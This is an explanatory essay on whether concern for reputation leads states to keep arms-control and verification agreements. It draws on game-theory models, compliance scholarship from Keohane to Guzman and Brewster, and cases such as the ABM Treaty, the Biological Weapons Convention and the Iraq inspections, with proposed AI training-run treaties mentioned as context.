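# Does Reputation Make States Keep Arms-Control and Verification Agreements?

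## Arms-control agreements and the problem of enforcing them

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. The political scientist Vaynman writes in *Enemies in Agreement* that this is still the most widely accepted definition. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes both bargains between equals and terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

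No world government enforces arms-control agreements, yet states often keep them for years. One explanation is reputation: governments honour even agreements they would rather drop, because being known for breaking their word would make later agreements harder to reach. Whether this is true now matters a great deal, because several research groups have proposed treaties to limit the development of advanced AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties to such a treaty could not switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and concludes that the great powers' main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to their reputations.

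### What the agreements limit

Most arms-control agreements cap, ban or restrict the location of something that outsiders can count or recognise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site inspections, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. The Biological Weapons Convention is a ban. A demilitarised zone restricts where weapons may be placed without capping or banning them.

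Parties to an arms-control agreement may want different things from it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over a rival. In the naval treaties between the world wars, Britain and the United States imposed a ten-to-six ratio of naval strength in their favour on Japan, which later cheated. A party that thinks the terms are lopsided has an extra reason to break them. Perkovich's *No Losers* adds that if the military balance shifts after a fair agreement is made, the side that has lost ground becomes interested in cheating or leaving.

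Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduce surprise without limiting what states can build. Schelling and Halperin's definition includes them, but they pose a much smaller enforcement problem. *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A government gains little by ignoring such a channel, whereas it may gain a military advantage by hiding missiles above an agreed limit.

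### Why nobody can compel a major power

When a firm breaks a contract, the other side can sue, and bailiffs can collect if the loser won't pay. Both steps are weak between states. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and major powers seldom accept it for questions of armament. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and it has sanctioned North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. But the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain each hold a veto, so each can block an order against itself. Even without the veto, enforcing such an order by force would mean attacking a state with nuclear weapons.

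Political declarations are weaker still, because they create no legal duty. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November 2026. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In practice, states generally cannot be forced to comply with ratified treaties either.

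Some scholars conclude that arms-control agreements only commit powerful states to what they already intended to do. Vaynman describes this view and sets it aside without trying to refute it. The view remains a serious alternative to the reputational explanation, because a state that never wanted the forbidden weapon will comply regardless of its reputation.

### Terms

The examples come from treaties that recur throughout the debate.

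- Compliance: doing what an agreement in force requires. By 2018 the United States and Russia had made the reductions that New START demanded.
- Violation, or breach: acting against an agreement while still bound by it, openly or in secret. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade.
- Suspension: ceasing to perform some or all duties for a time without leaving. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in New START's inspections and data exchanges. Washington called the step legally invalid, which shows how thin the line between suspension and violation can be.
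- Withdrawal: ending one's obligations by the agreement's own exit procedure. The United States gave six months' notice and left the ABM Treaty in 2002.
- Verification: gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' accounts of their nuclear material against what its inspectors find.
- National technical means: a state's own remote monitoring. American satellites counted Soviet missile silos from orbit.
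- On-site inspection: visits by foreign or international inspectors to declared or suspected sites. New START allowed each side up to 18 a year.

Withdrawing from an arms-control agreement can leave the world with as many missiles as violating it, but a state that withdraws uses a right that its partners granted when they signed.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed not to build a new missile. Each can keep the agreement or build the missile in secret. The scores below rank the outcomes for each rival, with higher scores being better.

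| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A builds | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A state that builds while its rival keeps the agreement gets 4, for its military lead, and the rival gets 0. If both build, each gets 1, because both have paid for an arms race and neither is ahead. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A by one point in either case. B can reason the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

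This result depends on the payoffs. If the 4 were a 2, a lead over a trusting rival would be worth less than mutual restraint, and A would prefer to hold back as long as it expected B to do so. A would then build only out of fear, and reassurance might be enough to calm it. Real governments often can't tell which of the two games their rival is playing, and Vaynman bases her account of arms control on that uncertainty. She argues that states can manage informally when they are confident of each other's restraint, and that they sign nothing when they are sure they will be cheated. In her account, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the risk when an adversary's intentions have become hard to read.

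Monitoring reduces the temptation to cheat, because a state that expects to be caught early can't count on gaining from it. But inspections and satellites cost money, and inspectors sent to count missiles may also learn how to destroy them. If monitoring misses cheating or reveals too much about a state's weapons, that state can end up worse off than with no agreement.

### Three reasons to comply anyway

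The table covers only a single round. Real states go on dealing with one another, and a later loss can offset the gain from cheating. With the original scores, restraint is the better choice against a partner who is also holding back if cheating would lead to a later loss worth more than one point, after discounting for delay and for the chance that nobody notices.

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman gave three reasons why a state would lose by breaking an agreement, and these have since become standard. As Thompson, a political scientist at Ohio State University, sums them up, other states may stop cooperating in turn (reciprocity), they may punish the state (retaliation), and future partners may see it as untrustworthy (reputation).

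A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A treaty caps states A and B at 100 missiles each. B hides 20 more in tunnels, and A's satellites photograph the trucks carrying them. A third state, C, has no stake in the missile treaty but is negotiating a chemical-weapons ban with B.

Reciprocity predicts that A will stop complying with the same treaty by turning away B's inspectors and building 20 missiles of its own. B's other agreements will continue as before. B's payoff, which was 4 for a while, will fall to 1.

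If A relies on retaliation, it punishes B by means outside the treaty. It might freeze the assets of B's banks, and press its allies to do the same, until B destroys the extra missiles. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so each ally has a motive to let the others impose them.

The reputational prediction is about C, which has no part to play in reciprocity or retaliation. C has lost nothing and does not want to punish B, but it has learned something about how B treats its promises. It therefore insists on inspections it would otherwise have waived, offers less, or breaks off the talks. A may do the same the next time it negotiates with B. B's reputational loss is the value it forgoes by failing to get agreements or getting them on worse terms. This mechanism appeals to theorists in large part because nobody has to make a sacrifice to enforce an agreement, since C is only acting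 in its own interest. But it works only if C hears of the cheating, believes the evidence, and thinks that a state that cheats on missiles is likely to cheat on chemical weapons too.

Here C learns about B's compliance reputation, which is what others believe, from past conduct, about how reliably a state keeps its agreements. If A did nothing about the tunnels, C might also conclude that A backs down under pressure. That would affect A's reputation for resolve, meaning its readiness to fight or stand firm. The two reputations are different, because a state can have plenty of resolve and a poor record of keeping treaties.

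The three are hard to tell apart in practice. When A demands tougher inspections in its next missile treaty with B, it may be doing so because it trusts B less or because it can exploit B's embarrassment. The clearest evidence of reputation's effect therefore comes from states that the violation did not harm, or from agreements on unrelated subjects.

Treaties with many members depend more on reputation. If one party to a landmine ban lays mines, the others gain nothing by mining their own fields, and each would prefer that another party bear the cost of sanctions. Guzman thought reciprocity and retaliation were not particularly effective in multilateral settings. A contributor to the international-law blog Opinio Juris went further in *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), doubting that reciprocity, retaliation or reputation really applies to certain multilateral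 treaties, such as the one that founded the court.

### Seven agreements

These seven agreements provide most of the cases for testing the reputational argument. The year given is when each was signed or, for the Iran deal, concluded.

| Agreement | Year | What it limits | How parties check it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | IAEA inspections | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
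| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate; annual reports, complaints to the Security Council | In force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | Ended in 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Bans US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001; national technical means | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
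| Ottawa landmine convention | 1997 | Bans anti-personnel mines | Annual self-reports; fact-finding missions possible | In force; five European members left in 2025–26 |
| New START | 2010 | US and Russian deployed long-range nuclear weapons | On-site inspections, data exchange, national technical means | Expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment and stockpile | IAEA inspections and continuous monitoring | Defunct; the US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

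The Iran deal was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, so the term "withdrawal" applies only loosely. New START's expiry left Washington and Moscow with no bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The Shenzhen summit produced no successor. China still insists that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts any limit of its own, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

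### Training runs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, in which many specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a very large set of examples. Engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading models in August 2025. Its drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use computation as an "available proxy". Chips can be counted before a run begins, and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases much of its case that states could track new chips on this small number of manufacturers. Computation is an imprecise proxy,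 because better data and algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested basing industry-wide limits on a different measure, which includes how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

These are all proposals, and no treaty limiting training runs appears to be in force as of December 2026. As VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this understanding. It also concerns how states use AI rather than how they train it.

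## The argument that states keep treaties to protect future agreements

The American lawyer Louis Henkin said in 1979 that almost all nations probably keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. *The Engines of Compliance* (2012), a review chapter, quotes him and adds that most scholars still found it puzzling that states kept their legal commitments at all. The reputational argument is that states comply because cheating would hurt them when they next want an agreement. Political scientists developed the idea to explain cooperation on trade and money, and lawyers then built it into a general theory of why states obey international law.

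### From Keohane to Guzman

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested governments could go on cooperating without a dominant power. Many of his colleagues believed that the open trade and stable currencies of the post-war decades had depended on American dominance and would not outlast it. Keohane thought cooperation could continue because of international regimes, meaning the shared rules and procedures that govern a subject such as trade. Under a regime, the same governments negotiate year after year, the rules define what counts as cheating, and it is easier to find out who has cheated. A government that breaks a rule for a quick gain therefore does so in front of partners whose cooperation it will need again. The argument became influential, although it takes up little of the book; Brewster (2013), a legal scholar, cites four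 pages for it. Keohane's cases came from trade, finance and oil. A government that loses money because a partner cheated over tariffs can adjust, but it may not get the chance if the partner cheated over missiles.

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had both served in the US government, argued that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. This is partly because governments negotiate terms that suit them, and partly because officials follow established rules by routine instead of working out each time whether complying serves the state's interests. The Chayeses attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the years a state needs to change its economy, so they thought help and persuasion would achieve more than penalties. Their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995) gave reputation a wider meaning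 than Keohane had. It argued that a modern state can get little done unless others accept it as a member in good standing of the organisations that manage trade, finance and security, and that a government risks that standing if it repeatedly has to excuse its violations.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that compliance rates are high because most treaties require little more than states would have done without them.

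Guzman returned to Keohane's assumption that states are self-interested. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that governments have no preference for compliance as such, no respect for a rule's legitimacy and no sense that their own consent binds them. He defends these assumptions by arguing that no other coherent model of state behaviour generates predictions. His 2002 article *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* had already treated international law as a set of promises that matter to the extent that breaking them damages a state's reputation or brings direct penalties. *How International Law Works* (2008) developed the theory at book length and gave reputation more weight than other writers had. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, reads the book as arguing that reputation is a major cause of compliance, if not the primary one.

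States don't make every agreement as binding and closely monitored as they can, even though doing so would make their promises more credible. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, a draft of an article published in 2005, attributes this to how violations are penalised. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, whereas a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and its partner receives nothing. The European Union, which allows money damages in limited circumstances, was the only non-commercial exception he knew of. Two governments negotiating a treaty know that either of them may break it, and that inspectors or a tribunal would then publicise the violation, increasing the violator's loss without compensating its partner. They may therefore choose a weaker agreement on purpose.

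Guzman lists three ways to strengthen a commitment: a binding legal form, a procedure for settling disputes, and monitoring. States can combine these in different ways. The Iran nuclear deal was not legally binding but included continuous monitoring, while the Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectorate. The convention's design fits Guzman's account, but the difficulty of inspecting laboratories would also explain it.

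### Four premises

Taken together, these writings yield an argument with four premises.

1. Other states learn of the violation and who committed it.
2. They infer that the violator will be less reliable in future.
3. They therefore offer it fewer agreements, or worse ones.
4. The leaders who decide whether to cheat value those agreements more than the gain from cheating.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. In the earlier example, state B hides missiles while it negotiates a chemical-weapons ban with state C. C may never hear of the missiles, or may think they are irrelevant to chemical weapons. C may distrust B but still sign on the original terms, because a ban without B would be worthless. Or C may leave the talks, and B's president may not mind, because he wanted the missiles more than the ban.

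B's leaders must also foresee C's reaction before they cheat. If they don't expect to lose their reputation, the loss can't deter them, although the next government may learn from it.

The argument depends heavily on inferring a state's future reliability from its past conduct. Brewster points out that if past conduct is a poor guide to future conduct, reputation loses much of its power to secure compliance. In that case, C would have no reason to change its terms, however much it disapproved of the missiles.

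### When conduct changes a reputation

Scholars had invoked reputation for two decades without explaining how it worked. In the abstract of another paper titled *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2008) wrote that no theory in law or political science yet explained in detail how states gain and lose a reputation for compliance.

Guzman's 2006 essay offers a simple model based on what a state gives up by keeping its promise, apart from any effect on its reputation. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it gives up no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower amount, Y. Guzman gives no figures, so this example uses 8 for X and 3 for Y.

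| Cost of complying | What observers expect of a state with a good reputation | What observers expect of a state with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It complies | It complies |
| 5 | It complies | It violates |
| 12 | It violates | It violates |

Observers change their minds about a state only when it surprises them. When complying has a cost of 2, they expect both states to comply, so either would damage its reputation by cheating and neither would improve it by complying. At a cost of 5, they expect only the state with a good reputation to comply. That state damages its reputation if it cheats, while the state with a bad reputation loses nothing by cheating and improves its reputation if it complies. At 12, observers expect both states to cheat, so neither loses any reputation by doing so.

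Guzman argues that a state does not improve its reputation by keeping a promise that is easy to keep. If Iceland and Lesotho signed a non-aggression pact, both would keep it forever, but Iceland's reputation would not improve because other states would learn nothing about how it behaves when keeping a promise is difficult.

Guzman's 2008 book also argued that a state earns no credit for keeping a promise that demands nothing of it, using the example of landlocked Bolivia promising to keep its ports open. A contributor to Opinio Juris disputed this the same year, arguing that most members of the International Criminal Court are in Bolivia's position because they don't send troops abroad, yet they gain credit for joining while the United States loses credit for staying out. This may well be true, but it seems to be a different kind of credit. Brewster separates a reputation for compliance from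 a reputation as a "good global citizen", since a government can keep every treaty it has signed and still have a poor reputation for refusing to sign others. Governments may want both, but a partner can judge whether a state would keep a burdensome promise only from its reputation for compliance.

In Guzman's extreme example, a state in civil war breaks an environmental treaty because parts of the country are too dangerous for its officials to enter. Other governments already know about the war, so they learn nothing new from the violation, and the state's reputation does not suffer. The same reasoning is troubling for arms control because it implies that building a banned weapon carries no reputational penalty if the advantage is so large that every government expects its rivals to build it. A violator also has a reason to persuade others that any state in its place would have done the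 same.

Guzman's model assumes that observers know how much a state gives up by complying, and he admits that this is a strong assumption. Rivals in arms control rarely have this information. If a state stays under its missile limit for ten years, its rival cannot easily tell whether the state wanted more missiles but held back, or never wanted more. The state's compliance may then add little to its reputation, and the rival may keep asking for inspections.

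The model also explains why two states with equally good reputations may behave differently. A good reputation helps a state in each future negotiation, so a state that expects many negotiations gains more from keeping it. If both states face a temptation of 5, the one that expects more negotiations complies, while the other cheats and accepts the loss of its reputation.

### How much temptation reputation can outweigh

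A simple inequality, which is this reference's own illustration and not a formula from Keohane or Guzman, puts the four premises together. A government complies if

G ≤ p·s·v·d/(1−d)

G is the gain from cheating, and p is the chance that others detect the violation and attribute it to the right state. If they do, the violator loses a share s of the value of future agreements, which are worth v per year. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a benefit next year relative to the same benefit today. The fraction d/(1−d) is the sum of the weights for all future years, which are d for next year, d² for the year after, and so on without end.

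If v = 10 and d = 0.9, the fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so all future agreements together are worth 90 today. A violator that loses a fifth of that value (s = 0.2) loses 18. If others have an even chance of catching the violation (p = 0.5), the expected loss is 9. The government therefore keeps the treaty when it would gain 9 or less by cheating.

If d falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the fraction falls to 1 and future agreements are worth 10. A fifth of that is 2, and the expected loss is 1. The government will now cheat for any gain above 1, even though the inspectors and partners are the same.

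Because the formula multiplies its terms, reputation does not deter cheating if any one of them is zero. For example, a government that is certain of going undetected does not risk its reputation by cheating, however much it values future agreements. The formula leaves out reciprocity and retaliation, which would give states further reasons not to cheat. It also assumes that a lost reputation never recovers, which makes the threshold too high if partners forgive.

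Brewster gives a reason to think that governments often discount the future heavily. States last indefinitely, but governments make the decisions, and a government with two years left in office may count only those two years. With d at 0.9, two years come to 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71, instead of 9, so the threshold in the first example drops from 9 to about 1.7. She expects a leader's concern for reputation to vary with the electoral calendar. Loyalty to a party lengthens the horizon somewhat, but parties have to win elections too. A dictator may take a long view when he feels secure, but not when he faces a revolt. Brewster concludes that theories that treat the state as a single long-lived person exaggerate the effect of reputation on compliance. Her point is weaker when a leader wants a particular agreement soon, since two years can be long enough to lose it.

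The formula treats s as fixed, but in Guzman's model s depends on the gain from cheating. Once that gain passes X, observers expect the violation and s falls to zero. Reputation may therefore deter cheating for moderate gains but not for gains above X. For a treaty on weapons that could decide a war, this is a more serious weakness than a low value of v.

The formula also counts lost agreements as the only harm to a violator. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in a Washington University law journal, observes that scholars of Guzman's school usually do the same, and that if this were the only harm, international law might be powerless in high-stakes security matters. The article proposes that other states may also take a violation as a sign that the violator threatens them, and might then arm or form alliances against it. That reaction could deter a major power more than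 losing a treaty would. But other states would be reacting out of fear of what the violator will do next, and a state could provoke the same fear by lawfully building up its forces.

### Goldsmith and Posner's doubts

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, argued in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that international law achieves much less than its proponents claim. They share Guzman's assumption that states are rational and self-interested, and accept that states sometimes keep treaties for fear of retaliation or of a damaged reputation. They use both motives to explain agreements between two states. But they doubt that treaties with many members can solve genuine collective-action problems, where each state gains by leaving the effort to others. On this view, reputation might help sustain New START, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty would need some other support.

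They had four reasons for discounting reputation in such treaties, and Guzman's 2006 essay answers each. One, taken from Downs and Michael Jones, was that a state may have several reputations, such as a good one on trade and a bad one on the environment. Guzman replies that a state would then protect its good reputation on trade even more carefully.

They also pointed out that states ignore obsolete treaties without anyone thinking worse of them. Guzman agrees but sees no problem for his argument, because nobody expects compliance with an obsolete treaty and so nobody learns anything from a violation. He adds that treaties can be partly obsolete. Some commitments among NATO members, for example, may carry less weight than they did in the Cold War, so breaking one would do less damage to a state's reputation.

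The other two doubts were that states also care about other kinds of reputation, which may conflict with obeying the law, and that they comply with some treaties far more than with others. For instance, a government may want to look tough, and breaking a treaty may help it do so. Guzman answers both doubts by saying that reputation acts "at the margin", meaning that it is one consideration among several and tips the decision when the others are closely balanced. Compliance rates should therefore differ between treaties. The risk of war is reason enough for a state to respect an agreed border, while a government may benefit from ignoring a human-rights treaty.

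This reply succeeds against anyone who would ignore reputation entirely, but it does not show that reputation changes many decisions. Guzman concedes that other interests outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade, and for arms control this concession matters more than the reply.

In 2008 Guzman went further and claimed that reputation is especially useful in treaties with many members, because every member can lower its opinion of a violator at once without harming itself. Brewster doubts that the lower opinion would have any consequences. Her main example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. If a member missed its emissions target, the others would probably not exclude it from the next climate treaty, since they need its cuts. Excluding a violator from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be self-defeating in the same way. More aid or easier terms might do more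 to keep a struggling member in. In her view, the threat of a worse reputation has force only if the violator could also lose agreements on other subjects, where its partners don't need its participation.

Brewster thinks that demanding more of a violator before it can join a treaty would backfire, just as excluding it would. More intrusive inspection may be an exception, because it gives the violator terms it dislikes, as the argument requires, while making the treaty work better for everyone else. But the violator could still refuse the inspectors and stay out.

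### What would count against the argument

A single violation does not refute the argument, since Guzman never claimed that reputation always prevails. A high rate of compliance does little to confirm it, because states may be keeping promises that require no sacrifice. Brewster's deeper objection is that Guzman's book offers no way to measure reputational loss, even roughly. Without one, the loss can be described as high or low in almost any case, so the theory can never be proved wrong.

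Brewster's example is the Bush administration's decision in 2002 to raise tariffs on steel, in violation of World Trade Organization rules. An analyst could use Guzman's theory to argue that the United States had shown contempt for agreements in general and would be at a disadvantage in negotiations on trade, security and human rights for many administrations to come. Another could use the same theory to argue that the damage was limited to that administration's promises about politically sensitive goods such as steel, farm products and textiles. The smaller estimate explains why Bush raised the tariffs, but the larger one could have explained restraint if he had held back. An analyst who can choose s after the event can therefore fit the inequality above to any outcome. Reputation becomes what Brewster calls "an error term", covering whatever part of a state's behaviour its other interests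 don't explain.

Brewster accepts that concern for reputation does some work in promoting compliance. She objects to building a whole theory of compliance on it without saying when it will be decisive. The charge is fair against explanations that scholars make up afterwards, and weaker against predictions that fix the size of the temptation and the likely audience in advance. Several findings would then count against the argument:

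- Third states offer a known violator the same terms as before, even though the violation was public and nobody expected it. This would contradict the premise that distrust leads to worse agreements.
- Governments react as strongly to violations they had expected as to surprising ones. Reputation might still matter, but Guzman's account of it as learning would be wrong, and anger or a wish to punish would be a likelier explanation.
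- States with many agreements in prospect cheat as often as states with few, when both face similar temptations and similar chances of detection.
- Records of a government's deliberations show that its leaders expected to lose future agreements and gave the loss no weight. One such case would prove little. A long run of them, in decisions that were otherwise close, would undermine the premise about what leaders value.

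Even a strong correlation between good reputations and compliance would not show that reputation causes states to comply. Brewster notes that a reputation may reflect something lasting about a country, such as how much freedom its constitution gives the executive in foreign affairs. Leaders can do little to change such a reputation, so they have little reason to protect it. Other states could use the reputation to predict compliance quite accurately, even though it would not cause that compliance.

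Guzman called in 2006 for quantitative research on whether international law changes what states do. Such research is easier on government debt than on arms control, because lenders charge distrusted borrowers higher interest rates, and no comparable measure of trust exists for a missile treaty.

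## Secrecy and the chance that cheating is seen

A violation can damage a state's reputation only if others discover it and know who committed it. The chance of that, p in the inequality above, can vary greatly even for a single government, as it did for two treaties that the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then broke.

### Two Soviet violations

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside institutes that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials said publicly in 1980 that they suspected a leak, but anthrax occurs in livestock, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments got a detailed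 inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors either, but a Soviet violation of it was far easier to see. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar almost certainly violated the treaty, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament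 that it did.

Outsiders could find the radar without access to the site, and it was clear whose it was, but the two governments argued for six years about its purpose. To expose a violation, an outsider has to see the object and then show that the treaty forbids it. Both were hard with the biological programme, because equipment that grows bacteria for a weapon can look like equipment that grows them for a vaccine.

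Delay also protects a violator. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the convention was signed. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss that far in the future has only about a sixth of the weight of the same loss today. Soviet leaders in the 1970s could reasonably expect that their successors would bear any damage to the country's reputation.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors might have uncovered the biological programme much sooner, so why do states sign treaties without them? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, approach this question through arms races. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save some of this money by both holding back. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough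 access. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse that access.

In their model, state B may arm and state A tries to find out whether it has. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of whatever the two are disputing.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
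3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to start arming. This costs k and succeeds within the round with probability λ.
4. If B succeeds, everyone finds out, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it has tried and not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may attack or arm in response. Under a deal, B holds back and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B arming, the deal ends. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspections is possible only if

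d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλg − k

Here d is the discount factor. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most that A can offer as a reward. The gain g is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than after getting caught. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's expected profit from trying to arm.

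To illustrate with figures that are not Coe and Vaynman's, let d be 0.9, λ 0.1, k 1, S 3 and g 30. The right side is then 1.7, and the left side reaches that level when τ is about 0.59, so A has to catch at least 59% of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is more valuable and g is 40, A has to catch 96%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. B has to let inspectors in unless satellites and spies can meet it.

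Inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as where B keeps its other weapons, how well it guards them and how few it has. This knowledge would help A in a war or an arms race, and past some point A would do better to exploit it than to keep the deal. B can foresee this and refuses to allow that much inspection. This upper limit is the security requirement. Suppose it is 80% in the example. The treaty on the less valuable weapon then works at any detection rate between 59% and 80%, but the treaty on the more valuable weapon is impossible because it would need 96%. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

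If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. B could open itself to inspection until any cheating would almost certainly be caught, and both sides would save the cost of arming. The model also gives B a reason for secrecy other than hiding cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out in the article's online appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed even though A already knows that B will arm. B does so to protect its position in a possible conflict.

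The model has only two states, so it leaves out reputation among third parties. To add it, suppose that when A exposes B's arming, other states offer B worse agreements, which lowers B's payoff by a further 1. In the example, this has the same effect as raising S from 3 to 4. The required detection rate falls from 59% to 41% for the first weapon and from 96% to 69% for the second, so the second rate is now below the 80% limit. Reputation could therefore make possible a treaty that acceptable inspections could not sustain alone, but only if the other states believe A's evidence.

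The inspecting state's reputation matters too, because the inspected state has to trust it not to misuse what its inspectors learn. A state known not to misuse such information might win more access. But spying under cover of an inspection is itself hard to prove.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries. The first is between the United States and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies had good reason to doubt that they could detect cheating. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and afterwards it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

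Adequate inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security.

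Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The officials mistakenly considered only how a guilty Iraq would behave. If a guilty Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent but frightened one 80% of the time, obstruction should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that Iraq is guilty only from 50% to 53%. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That goes further than their evidence, since American efforts to overthrow Saddam suggest that Washington might have wanted him gone even if he had proved that Iraq was disarmed.

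Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for large warships but not for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British navy expected to hear of one "from one source or another". It conceded that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought these hardly mattered. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, which had worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain refused them, partly to protect the credibility of another agreement, the Locarno treaty, in which it had promised to help defend France against a German attack. Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low, and its ministers didn't want anyone to know. Inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep its promise.

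American-Soviet negotiations show that the trade-off can change. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles on each side, with extensive inspections. Moscow rejected this, and American officials privately did not want it either. The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on satellites instead of inspections, and limited the silos and submarines that satellites could count rather than the missiles inside them.

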